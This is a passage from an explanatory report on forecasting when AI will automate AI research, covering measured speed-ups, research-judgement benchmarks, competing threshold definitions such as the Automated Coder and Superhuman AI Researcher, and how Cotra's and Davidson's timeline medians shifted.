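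Automation was also further along in AI research than in the wider economy. By May 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This supports Cotra's view of the order of events, but it doesn't show which route will eventually contribute more to growth.

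The objection is more serious for the last step of Cotra's argument, from better AI to AI that automates science. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones if, for instance, AI became very good at tasks a computer can check while automating most other jobs still required data that nobody had collected. The result might be much better software and mathematics, but not the automated scientists Cotra expected. She answers that better AI researchers would find ways of learning from less data, but this requires a kind of discovery that AI had made little progress towards by 2026.

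### Measured speed-ups

Claims about how much AI speeds up research refer to at least three different quantities:

- **Task speed:** how much sooner someone finishes a given piece of work with AI.
- **Labour productivity:** how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration".
- **Overall progress:** how much faster AI itself improves.

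Automation can speed up coding far more than it speeds up AI research as a whole, because coding is only part of the work and finished code may have to wait for a reviewer or for available chips.

The best evidence on task speed comes from METR's trials with software developers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. A later METR trial found that AI made people between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which had no comparison group, people estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

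AI companies report much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, as without any AI. The AI Futures Project also reports a fourfold increase, as a geometric mean, for an Anthropic survey published in April. The March question covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so the answers are closer to a measure of task speed than of the whole company's productivity.

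Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain, since longer code isn't necessarily more useful. People would also have left some of the extra work undone without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would not have spent four years on them without AI, so they did not save it four years.

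Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive in any sense that matters for forecasting. The company had published almost no details of the survey, such as the wording of the question or how long people spent answering. He thought well-informed employees who had thought carefully about it would put the labour speed-up closer to 1.5. His own rough guess was 1.55 for all the work and 1.75 for research engineering alone. The AI Futures Project cites his private estimate of 1.7 for AI R&D labour.

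Anthropic partly agrees. It expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds the overall claim plausible. Greenblatt said that if the fourfold figure were right for labour productivity, he would expect coding to be fully automated in about 1.3 years instead of four.

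Even a true fourfold gain in labour productivity would speed up AI progress by much less. In Greenblatt's formula, it makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the same calculation to other values:

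| Labour speed-up | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 130 | 14.5 | 10 |

Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3, while the AI Futures Project's model puts it at about eight. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which Greenblatt thought far too high. The tenfold speed-up in overall progress in Cotra's example would take a labour speed-up of about 130, well outside the range for which Greenblatt trusts his formula. No one has measured a labour speed-up close to that, so the case for a manyfold speed-up in progress still rests on predictions of how AI will improve.

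The record of overall progress doesn't clearly show a speed-up from AI labour either. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, Mythos Preview delivered roughly six months' worth of progress in three. Wiblin points out that progress then seems to have returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, although the company's researchers were using Mythos heavily. He thinks the jump came mostly from training a much larger model. Two releases are too few to establish whether AI labour sped up progress, and researchers' use of a new model might take longer than two months to affect the next one.

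Wiblin also mentions an AI researcher who said that some tasks that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Such tools had only kept the field moving at roughly the same pace, because the problems had become harder. Similarly, Anthropic's research staff had grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress.

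Cunningham and colleagues compare these measurements with what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over that period, the gain would be about 9% per point, and the research loop would have about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If researchers had instead become 1.55 times as productive, which is Greenblatt's figure, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

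These are averages, and the gain per point seems to be rising. The AI Futures Project notes that the speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, though the earlier survey covered only 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also cite a sign that companies value AI labour more. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. These models use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company presumably expects the models' work to be worth at least as much as those experiments.

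### Tests of research judgement

As coding takes less effort, progress depends more on which experiments researchers run and what they conclude from them. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions using 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

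The test used moments when researchers had made a poor choice, which made the researchers easier to beat. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers. A model that can spot a researcher's mistake could still save a lot of compute.

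*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research, measures that saving directly. On each of its eight open-ended AI research problems, the model under test designs a series of experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. The coding agent is the same for every model. The score is based on how much compute the model needs, with experiments run one after another, to match the best of at least two human experts. A model that needs half as much compute as the experts is rated as having twice their taste.

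Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, with a score of 2.3. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. This progress is much faster than Redwood Research expected at the start of the year, and it weakens the objection that a shortage of compute would make extra AI labour nearly useless. If the result held for all of a company's experiments, software progress would be about 1.45 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even with no increase in labour.

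It may not hold for all of them. The benchmark covers only eight problems, and the researchers who built it chose both the problems and the scoring. In a similarly designed project at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, with a fixed measure of success. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

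Models do less well when they also have to decide what is worth finding out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results by the standards applied to a colleague's work. The best models met about 65% of the requirements in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

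Epoch's staff don't train leading models, so their tasks are only a rough guide to work at an AI company. But the weaknesses Hong found are in the parts of research that *TasteVal* leaves out. AI companies can already have people choose the problems and AI design the experiments. The speedup from this depends on how much of their compute currently goes to badly designed experiments, which AI can increasingly prevent, and how much goes to questions that weren't worth asking.

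## How the threshold is now defined and located

Cotra's 2022 *two year update on my personal ai timelines* set the threshold at AI that automates most machine-learning research and engineering tasks and makes AI progress many times faster. This definition was precise enough while the event seemed decades away. In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she pointed out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. By 2026, "automating AI research" could mean any of several events that might happen years apart.

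### From automated coding to automated research

The narrowest definitions cover only programming. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a milestone called the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers with 5% of its computing power. A company with 1,000 research engineers could then run 30,000 agents, which would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents must be able to implement any experiment, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

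The group's later AI Futures Model instead uses the Automated Coder (AC), an AI capable enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project considers the superhuman coder a similar but somewhat more demanding threshold.

The model's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), includes choosing experiments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

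Cotra proposed a different test on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She would call AI R&D fully automated, or nearly so, if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admitted that the 25% was arbitrary. She imagined people setting broad goals that would take a human team years, such as finding training algorithms that need less data. Thousands of AI agents would then run dozens of experiments on their own.

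Later in 2026, she defined three levels of automation that apply to any industry:

- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

Cotra thinks that crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. But output would fall to zero if people stopped farming, because the machines would stand idle, so farm machinery hasn't reached even adequacy. Chess programs have reached supremacy, because a human partner can avoid making them worse only by agreeing with every move.

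She applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants. Research comes first in her forecast because she expects it to produce AI that can learn physical skills from far less data. Production adequacy is close to the "self-sufficient AI" she has also written about. Production supremacy is far beyond that. She thinks it would mean people had nothing to contribute to almost any physical goal with a measurable result, such as launching something into space.

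### Which tests one company would pass

Most of these definitions compare the rates of progress with people and AI together (B), with the people alone (H), and with the AI alone (A). In an imaginary company, B is 100, H is 40 and A is 50, and the AI does most of the research tasks. A team of the world's best researchers without AI would progress at a rate of 70. In coding, the AI alone gets more done than the company's engineers would without it. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 agents per engineer, each 12 times as fast as its best engineer.

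| Test | Condition | Does the company pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2022 threshold | AI does most tasks, and B is many times H | Unclear: B is 2.5 times H |
| Automated Coder | A is at least H, for coding only | Yes |
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | No: 12 times as fast |
| Research adequacy | A is above zero | Yes |
| Research parity | A is greater than H | Yes: 50 against 40 |
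| Superhuman AI Researcher | A is at least the rate of the world's best team | No: 50 against 70 |
| Cotra's January 2026 test | A is more than 75% of B | No: 50% |
| Research supremacy | A is greater than B | No |

This company could truthfully announce that its AI contributes more to research than its staff do, even though dismissing the staff would halve its research speed. It also passes none of the three tests of AI production, because people still build and run the chip factories and power plants.

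Some of the tests have a fixed order. AI that reaches supremacy must also pass the 25% test, and AI that passes the 25% test must also reach adequacy. Cotra places the 25% test somewhat above parity. This is correct as long as AI makes the company more than a third faster, because H is then less than 75% of B, and any A above 75% of B must also exceed H.

The SAR and the 25% test can be reached in either order. If the AI improved until A was 72 and B was 110, the company would have a SAR, since 72 is more than 70, but dismissing the staff would still slow the company by about 35%. People can add a good deal to what AI achieves even when they are much less productive than it is.

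### Speed as a measurable threshold

A company that uses both people and AI can observe only B and would have to estimate H and A. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out. Cotra therefore expects AI research adequacy to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. In 2026 she thought AI agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks.

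Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, uses a threshold based on speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from growth in computing power or other inputs. The imaginary company would meet the threshold if its earlier rate was 40.

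METR studied Anthropic's internal evidence on this question in late 2026. Lifland and colleagues report that METR found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

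The second condition is hard to apply even with full access. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which tripling both labour and experiment compute triples the speed of software progress, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Once he counts the growth in compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

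Whether that leaves Anthropic above or below its threshold depends on how one classifies compute that a company buys because its AI has become useful. For Cotra's original argument, the total speed of progress matters more than its cause, because AI scientists arrive sooner whatever causes the speedup. But an acceleration that depends on buying more chips lasts only as long as the purchases continue.

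### Counting from existing models

Forecasters have also changed how they estimate the effective compute a threshold requires. Cotra and Davidson based their estimates on the brain, but from that they could infer little about what any particular AI system should be able to do. In 2022, Cotra illustrated the problem by asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding for millennia. By then, language models offered a more direct comparison.

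Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used that comparison in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. In his view, this had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He then estimated how much more growth to expect by the end of 2027:

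| Source of growth, 2023 to 2027 | OOMs |
|---|---|
| More physical training compute | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |

He argued that another jump of about the same size could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing limitations that keep a model from using its abilities. Examples include letting it reason for longer, use a computer and work on a project for weeks. He didn't include most of these gains in the OOM count.

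GPT-4 finished training in 2022 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so five more orders of magnitude would be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms became about nine times as efficient between 2020 and 2022, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is somewhat below Davidson's estimate of 10³² FLOP for automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks and far below his estimate of 10³⁶ for automating all of them.

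Aschenbrenner's figure is more a forecast of the effective compute available by 2027 than a requirement. He judged that this amount would probably be enough by comparing models with schoolchildren, which treats ability as a single scale. Models that could write large programs but chose research ideas badly don't fit on that scale. But his method had a clear advantage over the brain comparison, since each new model showed what another OOM or so had achieved.

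The AI Futures Model also starts from existing systems. It estimates how much effective compute an AC needs, then uses training compute, experiment compute, human labour and AI labour to project how effective compute will grow. As AI takes over more coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

After the AC arrives, the model tracks AI's research taste until AI matches the best human researcher and becomes a SAR. How long this takes depends partly on how much better the best researchers are than typical ones. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, assumes that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. He raised this estimate from 3.7 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which built the *TasteVal* benchmark.

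By August 2026, the model had three ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs: from METR's time horizons, from the coding uplift AI gives engineers, and from the leading AI company's revenue.

### Time horizons

The first method extrapolates how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute, until it reaches the length of task that the forecaster thinks an AC would need to complete.

Nobody knows the required task length. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median estimate was 10 years at an 80% success rate, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Their 2025 forecast started from 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

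They also disagreed with a simple exponential trend to some extent. People seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and the same may be true of AI. Lifland gave this kind of "superexponential" growth a 45% chance and modelled it by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the effect, leaving out any speed-up from automated research and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year:

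| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

With exponential growth, requiring a time horizon of 10 years instead of a month and a half delays the forecast date by more than two years. With superexponential growth, it delays the date by eight months, and the time horizon becomes infinite within four years whichever length the forecaster chooses. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to an AC, so the shape of the trend matters a lot. Past data can't show which shape is right, because a slightly accelerating trend and a straight one look similar over a few years.

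Impressions of new models have also changed the required length. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his median for the length required for the AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this moves his forecast for the AC about six months earlier.

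Measuring time horizons has become difficult as well. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's set of tasks is nearly too easy for the best models and contains few very long tasks. For many of those, METR has had to guess how long a person would take. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

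### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so forecasters extrapolate the amount above one. The AI Futures Project assumes in its simple version of the method that this amount doubles at regular intervals:

Time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. The amount above one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his values at a time:

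| Assumption changed | Doublings | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC, not 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, not 5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| Uplift of 4 now, not 2 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now, not 2 | 8.9 | 44 |

In the full model, the median uplift at AC is 32. Kokotajlo thinks 20 is more realistic because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Using 20 instead of 32 moves the date by less than four months, and this small effect is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The estimate of present uplift affects the date much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound, and the average from an Anthropic staff survey is 4.

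The doubling time comes mainly from the same surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from a model whose capabilities were unusually far ahead of the trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because colleagues he respects expected slower growth. The estimate would be too short if staff had exaggerated by a growing proportion, though exaggeration by a constant proportion wouldn't distort it.

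One reader of the update questioned the step from uplift to an AC. Uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't, or B with H in the notation above. An AC has to match the engineers without human help, so the relevant comparison is A with H. Cotra's farming example shows that B can be more than ten times H while A is still zero. AI could therefore provide a very large uplift and still be unable to do some essential part of the work.

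The full model assumes that AI eventually learns to do every coding task. The share of tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the modellers set to level off slightly above 100% so that it crosses 100% at a definite point. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important tasks, which the modellers consider unrealistic. They fit the curve to the present uplift and its growth rate, then read off the capability at which it crosses 100%.

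The assumption seems reasonable for coding, since the work has no physical part and AI has kept taking on harder tasks. But data on present uplift are weak evidence of how long the last few tasks will take to automate. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggests that the trend might slow if AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill, because engineers would still have to check its work.

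An AC would also automate only part of AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### Company revenue

The third method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which is its current monthly revenue multiplied by 12. The forecasters relate this revenue to capability, extrapolate it, and guess how much the developer would be earning when the AC arrives.

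The forecasters measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the leading score was rising by about 15 points a year. On that trend, the AC would be a year away if it corresponded to ten times the present revenue. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and they use a present rate of five to seven times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months, and a hundredfold increase would take 28 to 34 months.

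Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, although not always by much. When Cotra checked her 2025 predictions, she had two estimates of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2024, $4.5 billion from her source and $6.4 billion from a friend. By December 2025 the figure was $30.5 billion, which is nearly seven times the first estimate and a little less than five times the second.

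The larger problem is that revenue is only indirectly related to coding ability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by raising its profit margin, without improving its models. A company with an AC might also keep it for its own research. The definition of an AC doesn't imply any particular revenue, so the end value is a guess, as it is for time horizons.

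Each forecaster chooses their own weights for the three methods, and the group as a whole gives uplift the most weight. The methods produced similar dates. Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs before calculating the results, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the model uses the same projections of computing power and research for each. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured values that fitted its existing views.

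### What remains of training compute

In Bio Anchors, a requirement in FLOP came from an argument about brains, and its size determined the date. In the AI Futures Model, the requirement comes from trends in AI performance, and effective compute mostly serves as the scale on which to extrapolate them. The model even displays its results in ECI points, using a straight-line conversion:

ECI = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute)

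The modellers choose a and b to match the latest score (161 in August 2026) and its recent growth of 15 points a year. They note that effective compute has no meaning without some measure of capability, because an algorithm's efficiency is the compute it saves in reaching the same capability. They also write that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

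*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how capability grows with training compute. The AI Futures Model adds the assumption that the conversion is a straight line.

Data from Anthropic show why this is a problem. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Differences in the test settings make the comparison imprecise, but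 later training clearly added a lot of capability that pretraining loss doesn't predict.

Some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, so no single factor converts physical compute into effective compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

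These difficulties affect how to interpret Kaplan's further disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Willison (2025) had reported that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ FLOP, but that future models would be much bigger.

At first sight, 10²⁶ is ten OOMs short of Davidson's requirement for full automation. But his figures, from 10³² to 10³⁶, are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Kaplan's are operations that the chips actually performed. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of how much algorithms improved in the six years from 2020 to 2026:

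| Gain in efficiency per year | Total gain in six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3-fold | 730 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 6-fold | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10-fold | 1 million | 10³² |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic progress of roughly 1.3-fold, but the actual figure was threefold. It adds that both were close on spending and the price of computation, so algorithms were their main error. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold progress, and published estimates go as high as tenfold.

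With threefold gains, Claude models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP would be below 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, where automation begins in Davidson's model. Yet AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. With sixfold gains, the same models could be as high as 5 × 10³⁰, about where he expected AI to be able to do 6% of the world's cognitive work. Either algorithms have improved very quickly or his requirements were too high, at least for software. Kaplan's figure is consistent with both explanations, and it can't be used to tell how many orders of magnitude remain before AI automates research.

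Companies still need computing power, and not only for final training runs. They also use it to test ideas and to run the AI agents that do the research, which is why the definition of a superhuman coder includes a limit of 5% of the company's compute. Better algorithms also can't take full effect until a company has trained a new model with them. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Kaplan, whose company had released leading models with comparatively small training runs, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

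## How much the new threshold shortened median forecasts

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2026, she and several other forecasters expected AI to take over most AI research by around 2030. These dates are for different events, so part of the twenty-year difference comes from the change of target. The most direct measure of that part is the gap between the dates one forecaster gives at the same time for the two events. Another part comes from the belief that AI will speed up the research leading to later systems. Forecasters can estimate this effect by running a model with and without that feedback. The rest comes from faster growth in effective compute and lower estimates of how much compute AI needs, both of which would have shortened forecasts for either event.

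### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra's revision moved her whole forecast earlier, but it moved the near-term probabilities most:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which TAI has a 15% chance | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

The odds of TAI by 2036 tripled, while the odds of TAI by 2050 rose only by half. In her new forecast, the probability grows by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year in the 2040s. One reader thought this slowdown was too sharp. The slowdown also makes the ten-year shift less robust than it looks, because the median falls where the curve flattens. Assigning four more points to the years before 2040 would have moved the median about a year earlier, and assigning four fewer would have moved it three or four years later.

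She gave seven reasons for the shift, roughly in order of importance:

1. A model that automates most AI research would be enough, so the bar for TAI is lower.
2. The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently, which makes short training horizons more plausible.
3. The GPT-N anchor, for a brain-sized language model, deserves explicit weight.
4. Research progress depends on investment, which is likely to grow, and AI may automate some of the research.
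5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years.
6. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.
7. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

She also had reasons to expect later dates, such as the Chinchilla result, but considered them much weaker overall.

Cotra didn't say how many years each reason accounted for. The last reason on her list, a correction unrelated to the threshold, is the easiest to estimate because it adds almost one order of magnitude (OOM) to the compute available in every year. In Bio Anchors, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until 2040 and 1.8-fold after that, so one OOM equals two and a half to four years of growth.

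If each of the other six reasons were worth at least two and a half years, the total would be at least 17 years, well over the ten by which Cotra moved her forecast. The ranking is rough, but the effects must also overlap. An extra OOM saves fewer years once something else has moved the date into a period of faster growth. The first three reasons also overlap because they all make a short horizon more likely. Cotra came to think efficient learning was unnecessary largely because she had lowered the bar. Moving entirely from a three-hour horizon to a one-second horizon would save four OOMs, or about ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth. She moved only partway, so based on her list, the lower bar could have caused anything from a modest share of the shift to nearly all of it.

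Her worked example gives a better idea of how much of the shift came from the change of target alone. If automated AI research arrives in 2040, a tenfold speed-up puts AI scientists in 2041. Her 2022 date for the 2020 target would then have been a year later than her published date, so the new target would account for one year of the shift. The other nine would reflect changed beliefs about AI progress, including the belief that AI would accelerate it. With a twofold speed-up, AI scientists would arrive in 2045, and the new target and changed beliefs would each account for half of the shift.

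Cotra also named biases that could have affected the size of her revision. A large change would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to change too little. Other biases could have led her to change too much. Most people in her social circle expected AI soon, and many of them, like her, had built careers on that expectation. For two years they had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said her dates were too early. She admitted she should have been more curious about their objections, and she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress. She didn't know how to correct for these biases and expected her numbers to remain volatile.

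### What Davidson's model attributes to feedback

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) gives a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the same target and the same probability distribution for the training compute required. Davidson found a median date for AGI of 2043 with the FTM, against 2053 with the Bio Anchors method. He attributed the difference to the FTM's assumptions that developers will spend more on the largest training run, that AI will speed up progress by automating some of the work, and that developers can make up for a smaller training run by using enormous amounts of compute to run the AI.

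In his best-guess comparison, AI speeding up progress accounted for about six years of the reduction and higher spending for about two. This fits his finding that automation shortens takeoff in the FTM from 12 years to five. Elsewhere he estimated that letting models think for longer shortened the forecast by about five years. These numbers don't add up to ten because, as with Cotra's reasons, the effect of each change depends on which others the model already includes.

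A reasonable estimate is therefore that feedback from automated research shortened the forecast in a 2023 model by about six years, if AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The effect on forecasts of transformative AI could be somewhat larger, because Davidson's endpoint is AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and AI could transform the economy before then. But progress in the FTM is very fast by that stage, so using the earlier milestone would probably add little to the effect.

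AI's contribution to its own improvement can't explain why forecasts made around 2020 soon looked too late. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that this contribution had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, and that even a forecast of 2043 had come to seem late. Something else must have progressed faster than the models assumed.

### Faster growth and a lower requirement

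In 2025, John Crox reran the FTM with newer data from Epoch AI. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the original gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy, three years before the median of his simulations. Crox made two changes:

| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original best guess | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
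| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Epoch AI had found that the physical compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year and that the efficiency of algorithms was growing about threefold.

Crox lowered the requirement by starting from what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI R&D, and estimated that they had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. Davidson's thresholds for AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them are about six orders of magnitude apart. From these figures, Crox inferred that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

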